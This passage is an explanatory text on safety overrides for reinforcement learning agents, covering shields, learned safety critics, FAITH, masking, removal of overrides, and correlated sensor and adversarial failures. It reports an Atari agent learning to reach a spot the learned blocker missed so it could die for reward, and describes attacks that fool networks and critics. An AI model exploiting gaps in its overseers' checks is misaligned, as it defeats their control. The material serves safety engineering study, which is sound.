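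The agents used ordinary tabular Q-learning in five small environments with 202 to 2,000 states. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. It did not prevent all violations, partly because 5% of the agent's decisions were random and bypassed the shield. Brorholt and colleagues allowed this because a shield that blocks every unfamiliar action can prevent the agent from learning that some of those actions are safe.

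They also varied how far ahead the shield looked. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it tries to collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
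| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

In the crossroads environment, extending the lookahead from 25 to 75 steps made no difference, but 100 steps removed the danger entirely. An engineer who tested only shorter lookaheads might conclude that the setting didn't matter. In the gravity environment, the risk fell gradually with longer lookaheads, but so did the reward.

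The risk threshold in these experiments was 5%, yet in a simple aircraft environment about 8% of episodes were unsafe at every lookahead. There the shield mostly relied on its second rule, which allows the safest actions available even if they exceed the threshold. Under uncertainty, the actions that look safest are often the ones the agent has tried most, and Brorholt and colleagues think the shield also kept the agent on a familiar route because there was too little data to identify a safer one.

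### Safety critics

If an engineer can't list the possible outcomes, a safety critic can learn to estimate danger directly from experience. A safety critic is a second Q-function, trained on harm instead of reward, that can stop an action. The danger model of Lipton and colleagues also learned from past catastrophes, but it only changed the reward. Baheri and colleagues likewise used their recurrent predictor for penalties during training and left the final check to a hand-written rule.

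Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a critic that estimates the worst harm still to come if the agent takes an action now and then does everything possible to limit harm. Let *h*(*s*) measure the harm in a state, with positive values for violations and negative values for safe states. If each action has one definite outcome *s′*, the correct values satisfy

$$Q_h(s,a)=\max\left\{h(s),\;\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\right\}$$

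This resembles the Bellman equation, but it keeps the largest harm instead of adding up rewards. A long period of good driving therefore can't compensate for a crash the way it can in an ordinary Q-value.

For the car 120 metres from the lorry, let *h* be how far the front of the car has gone past the back of the lorry, which is negative while there is still a gap. Suppose that the car could pass through the lorry. If it brakes now, it stops 7.5 metres short, so braking has a value of −7.5. If it holds its speed for one second and then brakes, it stops 22.5 metres past the back of the lorry, so holding speed has a value of +22.5. An override that accepts only actions with values of zero or less would make the car brake, without a written rule about stopping distances.

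With a Q-network, the override can calculate the critic's value for every action and take the accepted action with the highest Q-value. Since the critic can use the same inputs as the network, including camera images, it may recognise dangers that an engineer would find hard to describe in a rule.

But scarce data and bootstrapping can make a critic miss dangers, just as they make a Q-network misrank actions. The equation also takes the *lowest* predicted harm in the next state, which tends to make a safety critic underestimate danger, just as taking the maximum tends to make a Q-network overestimate reward. An action is more likely to have the lowest value if its error is negative. If twelve actions are equally dangerous and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −10 and 10 metres, the lowest value will be about 8.5 metres too low on average.

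### Adding a margin for the critic's errors

A margin can make up for the critic's errors if the engineer knows how large those errors can be. Suppose no estimate is off by more than *e*. If the override accepts an action only when the estimate is −*e* or lower, the true value can't be above zero. However, this may leave no acceptable action. In the lorry example, with *e* = 10, the estimate for braking could be as high as +2.5, and the override would reject the only safe choice.

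*State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by requiring that the system can always move back from the edge of a set of safe states by some minimum amount. It uses a function *B* that is zero or negative throughout the set. From any state in the set, at least one action must lead to a state where *B* is −λ or lower.

A simple version of the argument shows how large λ has to be. Let the critic $\hat Q(s,a)$ estimate the value of *B* in the next state, with an error of at most *e*. If the override accepts an action when $\hat Q(s,a)\le-e$, then

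$$B(s')\;\le\;\hat Q(s,a)+e\;\le\;0$$

so the system stays in the safe set. The best action has a true value of −λ or lower, so its estimate is at most −λ + *e*. The override is certain to accept it if −λ + *e* ≤ −*e*, or

$$e\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The same reasoning applies at the next step, so the system remains safe indefinitely.

The car approaching the lorry needs spare braking power to meet this condition. If it waits until the last moment at which full braking can prevent a collision, it can't gain any extra distance. The engineer could define the safe set as if the brakes provided only 3.5 m/s², although they can provide 4. At 30 m/s, the car would then have to start braking about 129 metres from the lorry instead of 112.5. After one second of full braking, it would have about 4 metres more than the weaker brakes would need to stop, so the critic could be wrong by up to 2 metres.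 At 10 m/s, the gain is only about 1.1 metres, so the critic has to be more accurate as the car slows down.

He and colleagues also show how to avoid the weakness of a short lookahead. They start with a small set of states in which the system is known to be safe indefinitely, and give the critic values that measure whether the system can reach that set without harm. A state just before an unavoidable crash doesn't qualify, even if the crash lies beyond the lookahead. Increasing the lookahead can enlarge the set of states that the method classifies as safe, but the set is valid for a lookahead of any length. For most of their results, He and colleagues assume that the engineer knows exactly how the system moves. They tested the approach on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, which is far simpler than traffic.

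Testing a critic at random states can't establish that its error never exceeds *e*. If a million tests found no larger error, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than about three in a million states drawn in the same way. The override could still fail in those states, and dangerous situations may be especially common among them.

For a small system with a known model, the engineer can check whole regions instead of individual states, as researchers did with the aircraft networks. The engineer can do this without knowing the critic's correct values, by proving that every state in the safe set has an acceptable action, every acceptable action keeps the system in the set, and no state in the set is harmful. But these checks require a model of how the system moves. If an engineer trained a critic because no such model was available, any limit they put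 on the critic's largest error is usually an assumption.

### FAITH

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They describe the critic in FAITH as a "learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate". FAITH controls robots with many joints, for which checking every possible action would take too long. It has four parts:

- A task policy proposes an action that should earn reward.
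- A safety critic estimates the worst harm that could still follow.
- A backup policy learns which action the critic considers least harmful, and the critic uses that action in its training targets.
- A filter network changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the critic's estimate below zero by a chosen margin δ.

The filter learns by minimising

$$\lVert a_{\text{exec}}-a_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2+\lambda\max\{0,\;Q_h(s,a_{\text{exec}})+\delta\}$$

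where $a_{\text{nom}}$ is the proposed action, $a_{\text{exec}}$ is the action the robot carries out, and λ is now the weight given to safety. The first part discourages unnecessary changes, and the second penalises actions that the critic considers too dangerous. After training, only the task policy and the filter need to run.

The same formula applies when no action is acceptable. With a large λ, the filter chooses an action close to the one with the lowest predicted harm. The bounded-prescience shield returns control to the original agent in such cases, and Uber's system suppressed hard braking when it calculated that a crash was unavoidable. FAITH is instead designed to make the harm less severe. This requires a good measure of harm, because the filter can't distinguish a minor injury from a serious one if both have the same value of *h*.

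Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. When the robot had to walk without touching a protected area, it reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. In another test, a force pushed the robot while a person stood nearby. The robot kept its balance and stayed clear of the person after a light push, but gave up its balance and fell away from them after a strong one. FAITH had the highest safety rate of the methods compared in that test. The researchers also demonstrated FAITH on a physical robot, the Unitree G1.

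A safety rate of 99.95% means one unsafe case in 2,000. This may be a good result for such a complex robot, but it doesn't guarantee that violations can't happen. It also applies only to situations like those in the test.

One source of error would remain even if the critic learned its training targets perfectly. To make learning more stable, FAITH discounts future harm. Its target is

$$(1-\gamma_h)\,h(s)+\gamma_h\max\{h(s),\,Q_h(s',a')\}$$

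where *a′* is the backup policy's action and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose harm is certain in *k* steps, with *h* = −1 until then and +1 from then on. The critic's value works out as $2\gamma_h^k-1$. With $\gamma_h$ = 0.9, this is negative when the harm is seven or more steps away, so the critic considers the situation safe although nothing can prevent the harm. With $\gamma_h$ = 0.99, the same happens from 69 steps. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the discount factor has to be close to 1 when danger develops slowly. A margin δ also helps, because it makes the override reject values just below zero.

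FAITH reduces some of the other problems by keeping old unsafe and nearly unsafe experiences in a large memory, which makes the critic less likely to forget a danger. It also lets the backup policy control the robot from time to time, so that the critic has data on what happens when the robot tries to escape danger.

### Treating uncertainty as a danger

A critic may give a confident estimate in a situation unlike anything in its training data. One way to detect this is to train several critics from different starting parameters and compare their estimates. Suppose five critics assign an action the values −8, −6, −7, −5 and +3, where a positive value predicts harm. An override that used the average, −4.6, would accept the action, but one that used the highest value would reject it.

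The robust shields similarly use wide probability intervals for actions with little data and assume the worst value in each interval. But those intervals have a stated confidence level, which agreement among critics lacks. Five critics trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, particularly if the data doesn't include the hazard. Engineers can test how often the critics disagree in situations deliberately left out of the training data, but only for situations they can think of.

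Rejecting every unfamiliar action can also be dangerous. If a car enters an unfamiliar roadworks layout, the critics' estimates may differ for braking, steering and holding speed. The override still has to choose one of these actions, so it needs a fallback based on more than uncertainty.

### Which kind of override to use

| Override | What the engineer must supply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
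| Hand-written rules | Conditions for danger and suitable responses | A missing rule, a late response or a harmful fallback |
| Shield for the worst case | A requirement and a list of every possible outcome | An outcome missing from the model, or no action left to choose |
| Bounded lookahead | A simulator that can start from the current state | Harm that lies beyond the lookahead |
| Robust probabilistic shield | A list of possible states and enough data on each action | A missing outcome, or too much caution when data are scarce |
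| Safety critic | A measure of harm and examples of dangerous situations | An estimate that is too low, especially in unfamiliar situations |

Suppose an engineer designed each override for brakes that decelerate the car at 4 m/s², but a wet road reduces this to 3 m/s². A distance rule, a computed shield and a critic trained only on dry roads could all let the car come too close to the lorry. If the car could detect the wet surface, the engineer could change a number in the rule or recompute the shield for weaker braking. The critic would need enough experience of wet roads, including examples in which the car braked too late, to learn the longer stopping distance.

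A learned critic may handle a ladder on the road better than the rule or the shield, which don't respond to it if the engineer didn't include such objects. A critic that receives camera images might reject the action because the ladder resembles obstacles in its training data. It might also fail to respond to the ladder, and the engineer would have no proof of which it would do.

These strengths suggest using a computed shield for dangers that an engineer can model, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a critic for dangers that are harder to describe. If the critic can only reject actions that the shield allows, its mistakes can't weaken the shield's guarantee. But the two together may reject every action, and then the shield should normally have priority, because its assessment is provably correct if its model is right. This priority would be wrong if the critic had detected a ladder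 that the shield's model left out.

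## How the network and the override affect each other

An override that replaces actions during training also limits which actions the network tries, and therefore which mistakes it can learn from. After training, the override needs to catch the particular mistakes the network still makes, and testing the two separately doesn't show whether it does.

### What the network learns from a rejected action

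Suppose the network scores holding speed at 8 and braking at 6. The score for braking is correct, but holding speed would end in a collision, so the override brakes instead. The program can record the observed result of braking, but its designer has to choose what it should record about holding speed, whose outcome was not observed.

Nageshrao and colleagues record both actions. They store the braking in an ordinary memory with the reward it earned, and holding speed in a separate collision memory with the reward for a crash, as if the crash had happened and ended the episode. If that reward is −100, an update that moves the score for holding speed a tenth of the way to its target lowers it from 8 to −2.8, and the network chooses braking instead. Training draws on both memories, so new experiences of ordinary driving don't displace the dangerous examples. This guards against the forgetting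 described earlier, and in their tests it worked slightly better than replaying badly predicted experiences more often.

A simpler program records only the fallback action and its result. The score for braking then stays correct, but no update directly lowers the score for holding speed, which stays near 8 apart from side effects of other updates. The network therefore proposes holding speed again next time, and the override has to reject it again. The inflated score also raises the training target for the previous step, which includes 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 instead of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the network overrates the actions that lead into this situation.

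The program must not credit the result to the action that the network proposed. If it did, holding speed would get a score of about 6, which is the value of braking. That score would be accurate with the override there to brake but badly wrong without it.

Masking removes the forbidden actions before the program picks an action or finds the highest score for a training target, so the target for the previous step correctly includes 5.4. The network may still score holding speed at 8, but the program never uses that number.

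*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows how masking affects learning. It covers policy-gradient methods, which train a network to output a probability for each action instead of a Q-value. In its example, four actions have equal scores, and the agent picks one and earns a reward of 1. An ordinary update raises that action's score by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each. If one of those three is masked, the update raises the chosen action's score by 0.67, lowers the two unmasked ones by 0.33 each, and leaves the masked action's score unchanged, so the network learns nothing about the masked action.

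If the override is permanent and reliable, that gap in the network's learning does no harm. Penalties matter when the override might fail or an engineer might remove it, because they train the network to avoid some unsafe actions without the override. But they can also teach it the wrong things.

A penalty for an unsafe action can also lower the scores of safe actions. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), an agent that learns from invalid actions in the states it visits can suppress valid actions in states it has never visited, because all states share the same parameters. That result is for policy gradients, but a Q-network also shares parameters across states, so penalties for changing lane beside a barrier could lower the score for changing lane on an open road.

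The penalty also has to be large enough to make crashing worse than a long run of small losses. In the Ford reward, ordinary rewards are zero or negative. If the car receives −0.15 per decision in dense traffic and γ = 0.9, driving on for ever is worth −0.15 / (1 − 0.9) = −1.5. A crash that gave −1 and ended the episode would be the better choice, even though −1 was the lowest reward for any single step. This contradicts the argument in *Safety through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) that an unsafe action can never be optimal if it earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is certain to be large enough only if it exceeds ten times the largest ordinary loss per step.

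False alarms can also teach the network to avoid safe actions. In one earlier example, the Ford distance rule replaced hard braking, the safest action available, with holding speed. If the program counts this as a rejection, it records hard braking with the reward for a crash.

### Removing the override after training

In his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zoon (2021) directly tested what a network has learned from its rejected actions. He trained Double DQNs to drive a simulated car in a single lane with other traffic. His shield predicted the car's position and speed after each proposed action. It rejected the action if full braking from there would leave 10 metres or less to the car ahead, assuming that the car ahead stopped immediately.

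In one version, the program recorded each rejected action with the penalty for a collision, much as in the Ford study. In another, it invented no rewards and added a term to the training error:

$$\lambda\sum_i O_i\,\frac{e^{\beta \hat Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \hat Q_j}}$$

Here $\hat Q_i$ is the network's score for action *i*, $O_i$ is 1 if the shield would reject that action and 0 if not, and λ and β are constants. Suppose β = 1 and there are only two actions, braking, which scores 6, and an action that the shield rejects. The rejected action adds 0.88λ to the error if it scores 8, but only 0.12λ if it scores 4. Training therefore lowers the scores of rejected actions relative to the others, without changing what the rewards mean. However, the shield has to check every action in a state, not only the one that the network proposed.

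In a third version, the program recorded only the actions the car carried out. Zoon trained five networks per version and tested each network for 100 episodes.

| What the network learned about rejected actions | Shield during the test | Collisions per km | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | off | 0.0 | 6.0 m/s |
| Extra term in the training error | off | 0.0 | 7.0 m/s |
| Nothing | off | 1.1 ± 1.8 | 5.2 ± 3.6 m/s |
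| Nothing | on | 0.0 | 6.5 m/s |

The networks that had learned nothing about rejected actions drove well with the shield on, but by the end of training it was overriding about one action in three. Without the shield, results varied widely between networks, as one would expect if their scores for dangerous actions were largely accidental.

The zero collision counts are encouraging, but they come from little driving. An episode lasted at most 30 seconds, so at 6 m/s the five networks together drove no more than about 90 kilometres. Even if the true rate were one collision every 30 kilometres, the test could plausibly have recorded none. One of the training runs with the extra error term broke down numerically, and Zoon replaced it. The simulator supplied exact positions and speeds, and the test included no irregular events, such as a child running into the road.

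Huang and Ontañón used a mask while training agents to collect resources in a simple strategy game, then removed it. With the mask, the agents reached a return of 40 on maps of every size. Without it, they averaged 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, where they gave about 150 orders to invalid units in games of at most 200 steps. An invalid order in this game only wastes a turn, but a driving network that proposed forbidden actions as often would soon crash the car if its override were removed.

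Penalties did much worse than masking in that game. On all but the smallest map, agents trained with penalties never averaged a return above 1. But agents trained with a penalty of zero did no better, so the main difficulty was probably finding a valid order. A random choice of unit was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% on the largest. A car with 12 actions doesn't have this problem, so the result is weak evidence against using penalties in driving.

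Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, used hand-written rules during training and switched them off in every test. Their "safety cages" require minimum braking when the car is within 1.6 seconds of the car ahead, or within 2.5 seconds of a collision at current speeds. The car applies the strongest braking that either the rules require or the network outputs, so unlike the Ford rule, a cage can never weaken the network's braking. In one version, the agent also lost 0.1 reward for each moment it was in breach of the rules.

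The networks controlled the pedals continuously, so they weren't Q-networks choosing from a list of actions. A small network trained without the cages never learned to drive and crashed in all 120 test drives, while one trained with them never crashed. The comparison shows that the cages can make learning possible, but it provides little evidence about the rare errors of a network that drives well.

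A larger network benefited only slightly from training with the cages. It crashed 30 times during training without them and never with them, but neither version crashed in ten hours of tests. In those tests, the shortest time gap to the car ahead was 1.69 seconds with cage training and 1.53 without, but the shortest distance was smaller with cage training, at 13.4 metres against 15.3. Ten hours without a collision can't rule out a rate of one every three or four hours.

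The cages were probably easy to remove because the reward also encouraged the agent to keep a safe distance. The reward was highest at a gap of two seconds, where neither rule would normally intervene. If it had been higher at smaller gaps, the agent would have had a reason to return to them as soon as the cages were gone.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked in *Trial without Error* whether a learned override could prevent every catastrophe during training, and whether the agent would eventually stop needing it. A person watched an agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked catastrophic actions. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. The agent also lost reward for each action that the person or the blocker rejected.

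The researchers chose the catastrophes themselves. In Pong, the agent had to avoid moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. In both games, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, the blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate them.

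In Pong, forgetting caused the agent to keep attempting the catastrophe after it had mastered the game, about 1.2 times per 100 episodes. During further training, the probability it gave the catastrophic action rose and fell between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers stopped the training, the rate fell to 0.3 per 100 episodes. It fell to zero when they also made the agent always take its most probable action.

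The blocker therefore had to stay as long as the agent kept learning. An agent that had stopped learning and made no random choices might have managed without it in Pong, but the test covers only one simple danger in one game. For a system like Ford's, which continues to train on new data after release, the Pong result is a reason not to remove the override once interventions become rare.

A well-trained agent also makes it harder to train a learned override. In the Pong experiment, the person took about 0.8 seconds per observation and saw an attempted catastrophe in roughly one of every 166, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues estimate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days of human labour.

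### Gaps that the network inherits from the rule

The network learns from penalties only about violations that the override detects. In the Ford algorithm, an action that passes the rules goes into the ordinary memory with its ordinary reward, even if it makes a crash unavoidable.

In the earlier example, the Ford rule requires a gap of 105 metres, so it lets the car hold its speed 120 metres from a stationary lorry and then intervenes too late. The program records a good reward for that second of driving at the desired speed. The car later hits the lorry while braking hard.

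A crash enters the collision memory only at that point, and the action recorded with it is the hard braking in the last second. The mistake was holding speed at 120 metres, four decisions earlier. The score for that action can fall only as bootstrapping carries the penalty back, one step at a time. If the penalty is 100 and γ is 0.9, the score should eventually settle near −66, but only if the agent meets enough stationary lorries. If the training simulator contains none, the network won't learn from either the rule or crashes that holding speed there is unsafe.

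The number of interventions can therefore fall without the system becoming safer. Suppose a network proposes 1,000 unsafe actions per million decisions, of which the override catches 990 and misses 10. Further training on the rejected actions reduces the 990 to 99 but doesn't affect the 10 that the override misses. Interventions have fallen by 90%, yet the car still carries out 10 unsafe actions per million decisions. The override's miss rate has risen from 1% to about 9%, even though its rules are the same.

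This example is pessimistic in one respect, because a network that has learned not to hold speed at 100 metres may also score holding speed lower at 110, where the rule doesn't apply. Penalties that spread to similar states in this way can close part of a gap in the rule's coverage. But the decline in interventions that Nageshrao and colleagues report can't show whether this happened.

If an unsafe action earns a high reward, training can steer the agent towards gaps in the override. In Road Runner, agents often discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, an early version of the blocker prevented this for about 16 million frames, until the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The blocker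 presumably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no override.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. But a short test early in training would have missed the gap, because the agent had not yet found the corner.

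### When both fail in the same situation

Suppose that in tests a network proposes an unsafe action in 0.1% of decisions and the rule misses 1% of unsafe actions. If the two failures are independent, the car carries out an unsafe action in 0.001 × 0.01 of its decisions, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that 1% of situations are unusual, such as roadworks with missing lane markings, and that both parts do much worse there.

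| Situations | Share | Network proposes an unsafe action | Rule would miss it | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.0002% |
| Unusual | 1% | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| All | 100% | about 0.1% | about 1% | about 0.03% |

The network and the rule each fail as often overall as before, but they now fail together in about 3 of every 10,000 decisions, thirty times as often. At one decision per second, that is an unsafe action about every 55 minutes instead of every 28 hours.

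In general, let *p* be the network's failure rate in a given situation and *q* the rule's. Within each situation the two failures are still independent, so the rate of joint failure is the average of *pq* over all situations:

$$\mathbb{E}[pq]=\mathbb{E}[p]\,\mathbb{E}[q]+\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)$$

The first term is what the joint rate would be if the network and the rule failed independently. The covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together, and here it accounts for about 97% of the total. In the worst case, the rule misses every unsafe action the network proposes, and the joint rate equals the network's rate of 0.1%.

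The 1% miss rate is misleading because it describes the rule in an average situation, while half of the network's unsafe proposals come from the unusual 1% of situations. The rule misses about 30% of all the network's unsafe proposals. An engineer can measure this more relevant figure by letting the network drive in a simulator, collecting its unsafe proposals and checking how many the rule accepts.

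It also helps to test the network and the override together in the unusual situations where they are weakest. A thousand decisions in such situations would include about 30 in which both fail, while a random sample of the same size would probably include none. The engineer still has to know which unusual situations make both more likely to fail.

Such a correlation is likely in practice. The network gets little training data on rare situations, and engineers are also most likely to overlook these situations when writing rules. If the network and the rules are developed in the same simulator, a danger missing from it can go unnoticed in both. In the Ford simulation, for example, neither ever encountered a driver who failed to brake for the car ahead.

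By the same calculation, halving the network's error rate in ordinary situations would lower its overall error rate by a quarter but would reduce joint failures by only 0.3%. Keeping the car out of the unusual situations would cut joint failures by more than 99%.

An override could also work best in the situations where the network fails most often. Suppose a different rule never missed an unsafe action in unusual situations but missed 1.01% in ordinary ones. Its overall miss rate would still be 1%, but the network and the rule would both fail in only about 5 decisions per million, half the rate expected if their failures were independent. Two overrides with the same overall miss rate in testing can therefore differ sixtyfold in how many of this network's unsafe actions they let through.

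### Sensor errors that affect both

The network and the override often use the same measurements. The Ford rules use the distances and speeds that the network receives. In the study by Kuutti and colleagues, both the network and the safety cages used the time gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind a leader at 20 m/s, but the sensors report a gap of 50 metres. The Ford rule requires more than 45 metres in this case, so it would block acceleration at the true distance but allows it at the reported one. The same error may also make the network more likely to choose acceleration, because the gap appears larger in its input.

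Sensor errors that affect both the network and the override limit how safe the system can be, however well either one handles correct inputs. If the sensors fail to report the car ahead in one of every 10,000 decisions where braking is necessary, even a perfect network and a perfect rule will both fail to respond to it.

### Small deliberate changes to the input

An attacker who can alter the inputs can cause failures without a sensor fault. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly shown on Atari games that screen changes too small for a person to notice can alter a trained Q-network's action and sharply reduce its score. Changes designed to fool one network often fool another trained on the same task, so a learned safety critic that sees the same images may fail along with the Q-network.

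Many tiny changes can have a large effect because their effects add up. An Atari network commonly receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Let *D* be the score of the best action minus that of the second-best. If an attacker changes every pixel by up to ε, in whichever direction lowers *D*, then *D* falls by approximately

$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

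In the Seaquest agent described earlier, the average gap between the values of the two best actions was about 0.04. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes each pixel by one step in 255. The attacker could close the gap if its average slope with respect to pixel brightness were only 0.0004. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the slopes were equal, its typical effect would be smaller by a factor of 168, the square root of the 28,224 input pixel values. A network can therefore pass every test with random sensor noise and still be easy for an attacker to fool.

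The highway network has only 27 inputs, so an attacker can combine far fewer small effects and would need larger changes. A hand-written rule is even more predictable. In the example with the 40-metre gap, an attacker has to add more than 5 metres to the measured distance before the rule accepts the gap. But this advantage disappears if the distances come from a neural network that processes camera images, because a small change to the image might remove the car ahead from the inputs of both the Q-network and the rule.

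Certified defences replace tests with a proof that no change to a given input, up to a set size, can alter the network's action. One method calculates the range of possible values at each layer in turn. If a unit computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *y* is between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must be between 1.2 and 1.8. Repeating this calculation through the network gives a lower and an upper bound on every action's score.

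If braking is certain to score at least 7.2 and no other action can score above 7.0, the network will brake whatever the attacker does within the limit. If another action could reach 7.5, the method can't certify the choice. The choice might still be stable, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones. Training can narrow the ranges, though this often lowers performance on unaltered inputs.

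A system can also use the bounds to choose more cautiously, by taking the action with the highest lower bound. Suppose holding speed scores 8, with bounds of 5 and 9, and braking scores 7, with bounds of 6.5 and 7.5. The system would brake, because 6.5 is higher than 5. Other defences add random noise to many copies of the input and average the results, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

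None of these guarantees shows that the action is right. A network that ranks a dangerous lane change first by a wide margin can be certified for that choice, because no small change to the input would alter it. The proof also covers only input changes within the stated limit, and a missing vehicle is usually far outside it. Stability at one step also doesn't establish safety over a whole journey. That requires a closed-loop proof like those for the simplified aircraft systems.

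### Separate sensors for the override

An override with its own sensor can catch errors that come from the network's inputs. Volvo's emergency braking system, which was switched off during the Tempe crash, had its own radar and did not depend on the incorrect classifications in Uber's software.

The benefit of separate sensors depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in a million cases. But if heavy rain affects 1% of driving, and each sensor misses 5% of vehicles in the rain and 0.05% otherwise, both miss the same vehicle about once in 40,000 cases. Two cameras side by side would do worse, since the same glare or dirt could blind both. Separate sensors also make a deliberate attack harder, because an altered camera image doesn't change a radar echo.

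A second sensor can't correct a rule that brakes too late or doesn't cover a ladder on the road. The engineer must also decide what the override does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses fewer vehicles but responds to the false alarms of both. If each sensor gives one false alarm per 100 hours, the car brakes for no reason about every 50 hours. Requiring both sensors to agree would remove most of those false alarms, but then a failure of either one would prevent the override from braking.
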